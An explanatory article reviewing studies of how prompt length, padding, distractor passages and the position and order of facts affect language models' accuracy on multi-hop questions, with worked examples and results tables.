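# How the number, position and order of facts in a prompt affect language model accuracy

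## What changes when facts are added to a prompt or rearranged

Whether a language model correctly answers a question from facts in its prompt depends partly on how much other text surrounds those facts and on the order in which they come. *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model receives two short documents and the question "What award did the author of The Red Tree receive?" One document describes *The Red Tree*, a picture book that Shaun Tan wrote and illustrated. The other reports that *The Lost Thing*, a film by Andrew Ruhemann and Tan, won an Academy Award for Best Animated Short Film in 2011. The model names the award when the book's document comes first, but replies that the documents do not mention the answer when the film's document comes first.

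Vague wording cannot explain why one prompt works and the other fails, because both contain the same sentences in a different order. The document gives the award to the film and never says that Tan received it, so the second reply is defensible on a strict reading, but that reading applies equally to both prompts. A single example proves little, but over larger samples, Yu and colleagues found that the best and worst orders of the same documents could differ by 26 points on a 100-point score.

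Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI estimates that an English token averages about three-quarters of a word. The question and the two Red Tree sentences total 58 words, or roughly 80 tokens. A model's context window is the most tokens it can handle at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's current models, including the model's own output. The question and the two sentences would fill less than a hundredth of one percent of that window, so lack of space did not cause this failure. Anthropic also warns that accuracy falls as the token count grows, long before the window is full.

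Each of the two documents contains a supporting fact, which is a fact needed to answer the question. A distractor is a passage that isn't needed, especially one that resembles a passage that is. A paragraph about another of Tan's picture books would be a fairly mild distractor. A paragraph about Caitlín R. Kiernan would be a much stronger one, because Kiernan wrote a novel that is also called *The Red Tree* and has won the Bram Stoker Award twice. The prompt would then contain a second possible author and other possible awards. Padding is text added only to make the prompt longer, such as thirty pages of blank space.

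Answering the question takes one step, or hop, from the book to Tan and another from Tan to the award. Tan is the bridge entity, the term *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) uses for the entity that connects the two paragraphs. The forward order is the order in which the reasoning uses the facts, so here the book's document comes first. Some questions have no forward order. To answer "Which film was released first, Bichunmoo or Musa?", a model needs two release dates, and neither date helps to find the other.

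The order of documents can matter because most language models use causal attention, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) explains that later tokens can use what the model computed for earlier ones but cannot update it. In the failing order, the model processes the sentence about the film before anything in the prompt has connected Tan with *The Red Tree*. Unless the model learned that connection in training, the connection comes too late to affect how the model represents the award.

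### Six variables in one prompt

Suppose someone adds eighteen passages to the Red Tree prompt, shuffles all twenty, and finds that the model fails more often. The prompt's length is only one of the things that changed. Some of the new passages may look like the two needed ones. Those two have probably moved toward the middle of the prompt and away from each other, their order may have been reversed, and at least one of them is now further from the question.

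| Variable | A change to the Red Tree prompt | What else tends to change |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | Put blank space in front of the documents | How far the documents stand from the start |
| Kind of added text | Replace the blank space with passages on other picture books | Length, unless the token counts match |
| Position of the needed facts | Move both documents together to the middle | Their distance from the question |
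| Distance between the needed facts | Pull the two documents apart | The position of at least one of them |
| Order relative to the reasoning | Swap the two documents | Which of them stands nearer the question |
| Place of the question | Move it from before the documents to after them | Whether the documents' tokens can draw on it |

When a study changes two features of a prompt at once, its results can't separate their effects. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 70% when a prompt gets longer and also contains more lookalike passages, the added length may have caused all of the drop or none of it, or the lookalikes may do harm only in long prompts. Testing a third prompt, as long as the longer one but with bland text in place of the lookalikes, would help distinguish these explanations, while running more questions through the original two prompts would not.

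Liu (2026) notes in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that length "never grows alone", and tests the effect of content separately from that of length. The model has to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a prompt and return the code. Liu keeps the sentence's position and the prompt's total length fixed, but changes the surrounding text, which is either neutral (random numbers, random words, or one sentence repeated) or made of other "secret code" sentences. Any difference in accuracy then has to come from the content. The design is clean, but it covers only one artificial lookup task and mostly models with three billion parameters or fewer, which are very small by current standards. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of how well models understand documents, uses the same approach with more natural text, matching the length of on-topic distractors to that of random ones.

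Older studies often lacked such controls. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) argued in *Same Task, More Tokens* that benchmarks for long inputs changed the task along with the length, so a low score might only mean that the task was harder. Their test keeps the same question and the same two key paragraphs while the prompt grows from about 250 to 3,000 tokens. The padding is either copies of the key paragraphs, similar paragraphs from other questions, or unrelated text from books. They also place the key paragraphs side by side at the start, in the middle or at the end, or scatter them at random. The random arrangement is less controlled than the others because it changes both where the paragraphs are and how far apart they are.

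The position of needed facts in a prompt is generally hard to separate from the distance between them, and this has led to disagreement about whether distance affects accuracy. Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, reported that accuracy falls as needed facts move away from the edges of the prompt, and also as they move away from each other. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, divided a prompt of 18 documents into three blocks of six and varied the gap between two needed documents within one block. Accuracy often depended on which block held the documents, but hardly on the gap between them. Two documents in the same block can be at most five places apart, so the test doesn't show what happens when facts are much farther apart, such as at opposite ends of a book.

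A control can also introduce a new variable. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove distraction entirely by hiding the padding from the model's attention, but they left the gap in position numbers that it would have occupied. Accuracy still fell, and they attributed the drop to length itself. Liu replies that models never see a long run of missing positions in training, so the gap may do harm that ordinary text of the same length would not.

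Testing every combination avoids some of these problems but requires many prompts. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) combines four lengths, ten positions, four grades of distractor and four types of reasoning. With five random variants of each combination, this takes 3,200 prompts, even without varying the order of the facts.

For prompts that no experimenter designed, such as financial reports or sets of scientific papers, it helps to measure the variables instead. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, define three quantities. Evidence scope is the share of the prompt's tokens that belong to needed passages. Evidence dispersion is the share of all the other tokens that lie between the first needed passage and the last:

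$$\text{dispersion} = \frac{\text{unneeded tokens between the first and last needed passages}}{\text{all unneeded tokens}}$$

Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before. For the two Red Tree documents in a prompt of twenty equally long passages, scope is 0.1 and depth is 2. Dispersion is 0 if the two documents are next to each other and 1 if they are at opposite ends of the prompt. Swapping them changes none of these values, but a swap turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so order needs separate experiments.

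The position of the question also affects accuracy, and it differs from study to study. Yu and colleagues put the question before the documents, whereas Du and colleagues put it at the end, after the padding. Ok and Lee tested the effect directly with multiple-choice questions about a passage. Putting the question and its answer options before the passage instead of after it lowered accuracy by an average of more than 14 points across 21 models. An effect that large could easily hide the one a study sets out to measure, so results from prompts with different layouts need careful comparison.

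### Answering at once or reasoning first

Yu and colleagues' main prompt tells the model to give only the answer, in a few words. The model therefore has to find Tan, connect him with the film and retrieve the award before it produces its first token. For chain of thought, they start the reply with "Let's think step by step" so that the model writes out its reasoning first, and they ask for a short answer afterwards.

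When a model writes out its reasoning, later tokens can attend to the intermediate steps. In the failing Red Tree order, the model might begin by writing that Shaun Tan is the author. Those words come after both documents, so causal attention lets them attend to both, and everything the model writes next can attend to them. The model then has only the second hop left, which is to find the award Tan won. Ok and Lee give much the same explanation for why written reasoning should reduce the effects of order. However, a model that writes down the wrong author will probably look for the wrong award.

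Anyone comparing results has to check whether each model answered at once or reasoned first. This is not always obvious, because some models generate reasoning tokens that never appear in the reply. If an older model answered at once and a newer one reasoned first, a difference in accuracy could come from the model or from the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by running one model, Qwen3-8B, with its written thinking on and off. Levy and colleagues likewise prompted each of their five models both ways.

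### Question sets and scores

Experiments on multi-hop questions rely heavily on three public datasets. For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues had crowd workers write about 113,000 questions over Wikipedia, and in the standard test they shuffled the two needed paragraphs among eight distractors. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) made 2WikiMultihopQA by filling templates with facts from Wikipedia and the database Wikidata. It has 192,606 questions with ten paragraphs each. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue*, the source of the Red Tree example, by chaining single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops.

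Trivedi and colleagues built their dataset because many earlier questions could be answered by shortcuts. To answer one HotpotQA question, a model must, in effect, name the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The accompanying paragraphs mention only one person who is best known for a satirical novel, so the model can answer without working out who the author is. If a model gets each hop right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes a question of $k$ hops with probability at most $p^k$. For $p = 0.9$, that is 0.81 at two hops and about 0.66 at four. If the model can skip to the last hop and still be right with probability $r$, adding hops does not lower $r$. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want $r$ to be well below $p$, and below $p^k$ in particular, so that a model is more likely to be right if it takes every step than if it skips to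 the last.

When the Red Tree prompt contains only the two documents, a model can take a shortcut, because they mention just one award. A model that does so uses only one document, so swapping the two tells us little about how it combines them. In the full collection, each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including hard distractors, according to *ConRAG* (2026).

The simplest score is accuracy, the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. It needs reading against the score for guessing, which is 50% on balanced true-or-false questions and 25% on questions with four options. For answers in free text, researchers often count exact matches with a reference answer, or use the F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words. *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading-comprehension set, defines both measures so that they ignore punctuation and articles. If $P$ is the share of the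 model's words that occur in the reference answer, and $R$ the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and papers usually multiply the result by 100. Against the reference "Academy Award for Best Animated Short Film", the reply "Academy Award" has $P = 1$ and $R = 2/7$, for an F1 score of 44. A full sentence, "Shaun Tan received the Academy Award for Best Animated Short Film in 2011", scores only 74, although nothing in it is wrong. People lose points this way too: on *SQuAD* they scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, mostly because they included or left out inessential phrases. A change in F1 can therefore reflect longer or shorter answers as well as better or worse ones, and models that reason in writing tend to give longer answers unless the prompt asks for a short one.

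## The same facts in a longer prompt

In the 2024 test by Levy and colleagues, five models, GPT-4 among them, answered true-or-false questions. Their average accuracy fell from 92% to 68% as padding lengthened the prompts to 3,000 tokens, although all five could accept much longer ones. The fall is larger than it looks, because guessing gets half of these questions right. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

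$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad k = 2a - 1$$

If the model chose at random between the two answers whenever it couldn't work out the right one, 92% accuracy would mean it worked out 84% of the answers, and 68% accuracy would mean it worked out only 36%. This estimate is rough because some replies contained neither answer and counted as wrong.

Du and colleagues went further in 2025, arguing that length itself lowers accuracy, even when a model can repeat the needed facts word for word and has nothing else to attend to. If they are right, every added token lowers accuracy, whereas a long stretch of harmless text should be safe if the effect depends on what the added tokens contain. Later experiments have repeated parts of both studies, with mixed results.

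### Two facts in 3,000 tokens

Levy and colleagues wrote 100 questions for each of three tasks. In one task, a paragraph opens with "Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton", another with "Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker", and the model has to say whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. In the second, the model is told that a person is in a certain room and, elsewhere in the prompt, that the room has a feature such as a marble floor. It then has to say whether the person is in a marble-floored room. In the third, the model is given a logical rule and two facts, and has to say whether a statement follows from them. The facts are invented, so a model can't know the answers from training. GPT-4 expanded each key sentence into a paragraph of about 125 tokens without adding information, and the researchers checked the paragraphs by hand.

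Without padding, most of the models scored well on the questions. When prompted to answer only true or false, GPT-4 scored at least 98% on every task. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the five overall, scored between 74% and 81%, which was still high enough for a decline to be measurable.

Accuracy dropped significantly once the prompt exceeded 500 tokens, even when the two key paragraphs were next to each other. It was often highest with both paragraphs at the end, and some models did worse with them in the middle. Most models did even worse when the paragraphs were separated.

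In one version, the prompt contained only alternating copies of the two key paragraphs, about a dozen of each at 3,000 tokens, so the facts appeared throughout and there was no irrelevant text. To the researchers' surprise, accuracy still fell with length in all five models, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less than they did with irrelevant padding. This is the study's best evidence for an effect of length itself, but it isn't conclusive, because text that repeats itself a dozen times is unusual and that might confuse a model.

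For most models, passages from books did more harm than paragraphs from other questions in the same task. The researchers had expected the opposite, since text on a different subject should be easier to ignore. But they had left out any paragraph that mentioned the people or things in the question, so the padding from other questions contained no competing answers. The result therefore doesn't show that facts similar to the relevant ones are harmless.

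Some of the lost accuracy came from models not following instructions. As prompts grew, models more often replied that the text didn't contain enough information, although the prompt allowed only "true" or "false". Some also became biased toward answering "false", which lowers accuracy when half the correct answers are "true".

Chain of thought raised accuracy in most models, but by roughly the same amount at every length, so the decline remained. GPT-4 was the exception, gaining more from it as prompts grew longer. For Gemini Pro, chain of thought raised accuracy in short prompts but lowered it in long ones. A model could ignore the padding if it copied the two key sentences into its reasoning and worked from the copies. As prompts grew longer, the models did this less reliably, and some began to state their answer before their reasoning. The odds of a wrong answer were about three times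 as high when a key sentence was missing from the reasoning, and 3.6 times as high when the answer came first.

A common test of long-context ability, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, would not have shown any of this decline. On the same prompts, next-word accuracy rose with length while reasoning accuracy fell (correlation −0.95).

*Eureka* (2024) included this test in an evaluation of that year's larger models and found that every model also lost accuracy as the prompts grew. At 3,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 96% when the key paragraphs were at the start and 77% when they were placed at random.

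Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 82.0% on the 3,000-token prompts and GPT-4o scored 90.8%. Phi-4-reasoning, a version of Phi-4 with further training in reasoning, scored 97.7%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 96.8%. The location of the key paragraphs no longer affected the reasoning models' accuracy. Asking the models of early 2024 to reason step by step had not achieved this, so the training probably mattered. But with scores this close to 100%, the test is not very informative about newer models, and 3,000 tokens is now a short prompt.

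### Copying the facts correctly and still failing

A model might fail on a long prompt because it can't find the facts, or because it finds them but uses them badly. To separate these explanations, Du and colleagues split each problem into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of padding between the two. The evidence stayed in one block near the start, where models tend to find information most easily. In the main experiment, the padding came from essays by the investor Paul Graham.

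The experiments used four kinds of problem. In the simplest, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the task was to add three of them. The others came from standard tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). For GSM8K, the evidence included worked reasoning steps, so most of the solution was already in the prompt.

In a separate run, the researchers asked each model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly with 30,000 tokens of padding, the same number as without it. But its accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.2% to 39.0%, where guessing would give 25%. On HumanEval, Mistral-7B recited more problems correctly with 30,000 tokens of padding than without, but its accuracy fell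 from 34.8% to zero.

These results are striking, but the recitation check is weaker evidence than the phrase "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title implies. The recitation prompt includes an instruction to copy the problem word for word and supplies the heading for the copy, while the solving prompt for MMLU calls for an option number straight away. A model that can copy the evidence when told to may still fail to use it without that instruction. Recitation was also far from perfect in some cases, with Mistral's success rate on MMLU falling by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens.

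The researchers then tried to remove the distraction. They replaced the essays with blank space, moved the blank space in front of the evidence so that the question followed the evidence directly, and finally masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, at about 30,000 tokens of padding.

| Model and task | Essays between evidence and question | Blank space between them | Blank space in front of both | Hidden padding between them |
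|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable sums | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, variable sums | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

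Both models lost accuracy in every condition. The differences between neighbouring figures are less reliable, because the researchers ran each experiment only once. Mistral's score on GSM8K without padding ranges from 64.2% to 70.6% across the four experiments, so a gap of five or six points may be due to chance.

Putting the evidence next to the question recovered more than half of the accuracy Llama lost on variable sums but almost none of what it lost on MMLU. Distance from the question therefore explains much of the loss only on variable sums.

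The result with hidden padding is harder to interpret. Llama lost more accuracy with it than with visible blank space on all four tasks, and by a wide margin on GSM8K and HumanEval. This suggests that hiding the tokens caused a problem of its own, because hiding the padding should have helped if padding harmed the model by distracting it, and the two conditions should have given about the same result if only length mattered.

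### Whether length does harm by itself

Liu repeated the hidden-padding experiment on MMLU with two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. With 30,000 hidden tokens, their accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points, so the original result holds across more than one model and laboratory.

Liu then added a comparison that the original lacked, with the same neutral text either visible or hidden. In the secret-code task at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code 96% to 99% of the time when the text was visible, but only 48% to 54% of the time when it was hidden. Both prompts were equally long, so length can't explain the difference. This supports Liu's objection to hidden padding, which is that it leaves a gap in the position numbers.

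The blank-space results have a similar weakness. Du and colleagues chose blank space because it carries almost no information, and assumed that it would therefore distract the model least. Liu tested this on MMLU with Qwen2.5-1.5B and prompts of 4,096 tokens:

| Padding | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, hidden | 53.9% |
| Blank space, visible | 36.0% |

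Neutral text lowered accuracy by less than two points, while blank space lowered it by 23. Thousands of blank tokens in a row seem to be harmful in themselves, at least for this model, so adding them is a poor way to test the effect of length.

These experiments undermine the strongest evidence for a pure length effect but don't rule one out. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, and looking up a code requires no reasoning, so long prompts might still impair reasoning.

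*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested padding on questions that do require work on the text. The researchers gave models lists of items, such as film reviews, and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. They then added a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky to each item, which raised the average item length from 136 tokens to 326. For a given number of items, success rates stayed broadly the same. The researchers left the most expensive models out of this experiment. They also marked the start and end of the added sentences as irrelevant context, which made the padding very easy to ignore.

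The effect of padding depends on the kind of padding and on the model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded Korean-language questions to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens with Korean prose, English translations, symbols or lists. It concludes that length is "not a universal bottleneck", but some models lost a great deal of accuracy, particularly with English padding. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) added irrelevant text while holding the evidence constant, and found a decline that it describes as close to Du and colleagues' result. Irrelevant text adds content as well as length, so we can't tell from this result which of them caused the decline.

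On this evidence, padding often lowers accuracy even when it contains nothing that could be mistaken for an answer. The drop per token varies with the kind of padding, and 4,000 tokens of one kind can lower accuracy more than 30,000 of another.

### Larger and newer models

Du and colleagues found the largest losses in models with seven or eight billion parameters. They also tested three commercial models with blank space between the evidence and the question. GPT-4o got every variable sum right at every length, but with 30,000 blank tokens it lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1.0 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 also got every variable sum right, and its GSM8K score rose by 8.6 points with 15,000 blank tokens and by 6.2 with 30,000. Blank space is unlikely to make a model better at mathematics, so this gain suggests that such tests can pick up effects other than the one they are meant to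 measure.

The results for Claude can't support any conclusion about how it handles length. The rows for variable sums and HumanEval are identical in all four columns, which is almost certainly a copying error. The numbers fit HumanEval, where 148 correct answers out of 164 give the 90.2% in the table, while every other score on variable sums is a whole percentage. On MMLU, Claude fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% that guessing would give, so many of its replies probably contained no valid option. The paper also calls the model Claude 3.5 in the table and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text.

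*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) reports the closest test on recent reasoning models. The test put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before each complete problem. The needed facts and the question stayed together at the end, so the model didn't have to search for anything or connect distant passages. The problems were 400 olympiad-level mathematics questions from IMOAnswerBench and the difficult science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

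| Model | Mathematics, problem alone | Mathematics, after Shakespeare | Science, question alone | Science, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 85.1% | 82.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 78.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 81.6% | 78.0% |

With 400 problems, chance can easily shift the difference between two scores by about three points, so Gemini's loss in mathematics is weak evidence on its own. But all five models lost accuracy in mathematics, and gpt-oss-120b's losses in both subjects were far too large for chance to be a good explanation. The effect therefore persists in newer models, though most lose only a few points. The losses were even smaller on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, where Qwen3.5-27B lost two points and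 gpt-oss-120b lost one, but the padding there had to be shorter.

The models also reasoned less. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of 28,771 reasoning tokens when it saw the problem alone and 16,415 when the problem followed text from Shakespeare's plays. On easier problems, the researchers found that several models wrote a first candidate answer at nearly the same point in their reasoning with or without the plays. Most of the reduction came after that answer, where a model would normally check its work.

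Rodionov and colleagues also removed the last 64 tokens from reasoning that Qwen3-32B had nearly finished, and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without padding, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front as padding. The reasoning up to that point was the same, so the padding must have made the model more likely to stop. This fits their finding that accuracy dropped mainly on medium and hard problems, where checking is more likely to catch a mistake.

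The subject of the padding made little difference. When the researchers replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and their proofs, Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0% and gpt-oss-120b 63.5%, almost the same as before. Even a few hundred tokens of padding could shorten Qwen's reasoning by 18% on an easier set of problems.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested the reverse by shortening long prompts. In the BABILong test, simple statements about people, objects and rooms are scattered through passages from old books. Arjmandi kept all the statements and cut enough of the book text to reduce each prompt to a quarter of its length. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 20% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 33% to 43%. Claude Opus 4.7 (73% before and after) and GPT-5.5 (93% to 95%) did not change significantly. Cutting text also brought the statements closer together, so the gains may not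 come from length alone.

The effect of shortening a prompt depends on how it is shortened. When Arjmandi cut out the middle of each prompt, Sonnet lost 17.5 points, because the cut removed at least one of the statements in 99% of cases.

Opus 4.7 got more than a quarter of the answers wrong, so it still had room to improve. Arjmandi suggests that neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 did, which is plausible only for GPT-5.5. On questions that need one statement, Opus scored 100% without book text and at least 95% with full prompts of 32,000 tokens. On questions that need two, it scored 90% without book text and only 35% to 40% at 32,000 tokens. Cutting those prompts to about 8,000 tokens did not help. Each of these scores rests on only 20 questions, and the Claude models had to answer within 256 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning. Even so, a loss of at least 50 points suggests that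 padding can still seriously reduce a strong 2026 model's accuracy when a question requires joining facts.

### Reciting the facts into a new prompt

If a model can copy the needed facts from a long prompt but can't use them well there, it may help to have it copy them first and then solve the problem without the long prompt. Du and colleagues tried this with two separate requests. In the first, the model reads everything and recites the relevant parts. The second contains only the recited text and the problem.

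Mistral-7B gained a great deal from this on GSM8K with essays as padding:

| Tokens of padding | Direct answer | Recite, then solve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

The method also added 5.6 points when there was no padding to remove, so not all of the 31-point gain at 26,250 tokens comes from shortening the prompt. GPT-4o gained less because it had less lost accuracy to recover. On two sets of RULER benchmark questions about long collections of documents, its largest gain was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens. On the easier set, it gained nothing at 128,000 tokens.

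This success doesn't settle whether length itself does the harm, because the second request removes both the extra tokens and their content. That is an advantage for someone who only wants a correct answer, since the method should work whichever of the two is responsible.

It also differs from ordinary chain of thought, in which the model may copy out the facts but the long prompt stays in place. Rodionov and colleagues found some evidence that leaving the long prompt in place matters. They took reasoning that Gemma 4 31B had written after the Shakespeare text and told the model to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the plays stayed in the prompt, and to 71.8% when the plays were removed but the reasoning was kept. The latter is close to the 72.7% that Gemma scored when given only the problem. For Qwen3.5-27B, removing the plays changed accuracy by less than a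 point.

The method depends on an accurate recitation, because any fact the model leaves out is missing from the second prompt. Du and colleagues did not report RULER results for the small open models, explaining that retrieval failures directly lowered these models' scores below what they achieved by answering directly. Such omissions could be more likely on questions with several hops. In the Red Tree example, the document about the film never mentions the book, so a model that copies only what looks relevant to *The Red Tree* could easily leave out the award.

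## Added facts that help, distract or mislead

The effect of an added passage on accuracy depends heavily on its content. In the Red Tree example, the document about the film is necessary because it alone names the award. A page about soil chemistry is unrelated, while a page about another of Tan's picture books is related but doesn't help. The worst addition would be a pair of pages, one about Kiernan's novel and one about Kiernan's awards, because together they lead from the title to an author and then to an award, just as the right documents do.

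A missing fact usually lowers accuracy the most. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) asked six models questions from MuSiQue. Without any documents, the models had F1 scores between 1 and 5. With only the needed documents, Qwen2-72B scored 61, Gemma-2-27B 52 and Llama-3.1-70B 44.

Missing facts lower accuracy less on HotpotQA, because many of its questions allow shortcuts. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested a version without the paragraph that links the question to the answer, which should make the questions unanswerable. Llama-2-13B's F1 score fell from 68.7 to 44.2, so it kept almost two-thirds of its score. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of questions differ in size.

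When a prompt lacks the needed fact, adding an irrelevant passage can lower accuracy. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a small model called nanochat on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Nanochat's accuracy was 3.2 points lower with one irrelevant passage in the prompt than with no passage.

### Random text and tailored distractors

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models from 2025 on eleven sets of problems. Each model saw every problem alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a distractor that a language model had written for that particular problem. The researchers removed any distractors that might help. These are the scores on MuSiQue, out of 100:

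| Model | Problem alone | Random document | Random chat | Tailored distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 68.0 | 60.4 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 47.2 | 8.1 |

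The tailored distractor lowered every model's score the most, but the size of the drop depended little on how well the model did on the problem alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without distractors and lost 50 points, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 13.

Unrelated text can hurt more than a distractor tailored to the question. On MultiHop-RAG, another set of questions that need several documents, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 70.0 to 41.0 with a random document but only to 63.3 with a tailored distractor. Random text also hurt on problems that need no documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.4 to 72.0 on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, a larger drop than most models showed on the same set in Rodionov and colleagues' test with Shakespeare's plays.

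The paper's headline drop of up to 80% comes from the model with the largest loss, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose harmonic mean over all eleven sets fell from 32.4 to 6.3. One very low score can pull a harmonic mean down, and this model scored 0.8 on one test of tool use. The ordinary average of the same scores fell less, from 48 to 27, a drop of 45%.

Lee and colleagues also found that the more a distractor resembled the question, the longer the models' reasoning became and the less accurate their answers were. Models reasoned less after irrelevant text from Shakespeare's plays. Irrelevant padding may therefore lower accuracy by cutting reasoning short, while lookalike passages may lower it by leading models to check useless material.

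### Measuring how misleading a passage is

A passage can be on the right subject and still do almost no harm. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured the difference by giving a model a question $q$ and a single passage $p$ that doesn't answer it. They told the model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage held no answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

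$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

Researchers classed distractor passages as weak if they scored below 0.2 and hard if they scored above 0.8, then put one next to the passage containing the answer. Across seven open models on Natural Questions, a weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points and a hard one by 5.9 to 11.5. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, lost the least to hard distractors, but its accuracy still fell by 5.9 points.

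One of their questions asks which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The passage containing the answer says that Willie Nelson wrote it for *Honeysuckle Rose*. When the researchers added a passage about other Nelson songs in films, Falcon-3-3B answered correctly. When they added one that mentions a popular belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, the model named that film, even though the passage calls the belief incorrect. Llama-3.3-70B would probably have ignored this passage, since its distracting effect was 0.04 for that model, compared with 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B. But the models largely agreed on which passages were more distracting.

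### False trails through two documents

On multi-hop questions, distractors can imitate the whole chain of reasoning. In 2024, Bhuiya and colleagues added such distractors to HotpotQA. They split each question into its two hops, changed a detail in one, and had GPT-4 write a pair of paragraphs that answer the altered question. The new paragraphs replaced two of the eight original distractors, so the prompt stayed about the same length.

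One question was who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. In the real paragraphs, the game is *Spy Hunter* and Adam Dawes created the remake. The invented paragraphs describe *Road Blaster*, a 1983 combat game from Atari, and credit its 2003 remake to Jonathan Fields. Of the details in the question, only the developer's name rules out *Road Blaster*. GPT-4 answered "Adam Dawes" without the invented paragraphs and "Jonathan Fields" with them.

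Overall, the invented paragraphs lowered GPT-3.5's F1 score from 77.2 to 52.7, Mixtral-8x7B's from 68.1 to 48.4 and Llama-2-70B's from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-3.5's score fell 35 points with four invented paragraphs and 21 with two. GPT-4's fell 14 points with four. Participants in a user study had no difficulty finding the right answers, so the questions were still answerable. The researchers also checked 232 examples for contradictions between the invented and real paragraphs, and discarded the 13 they found.

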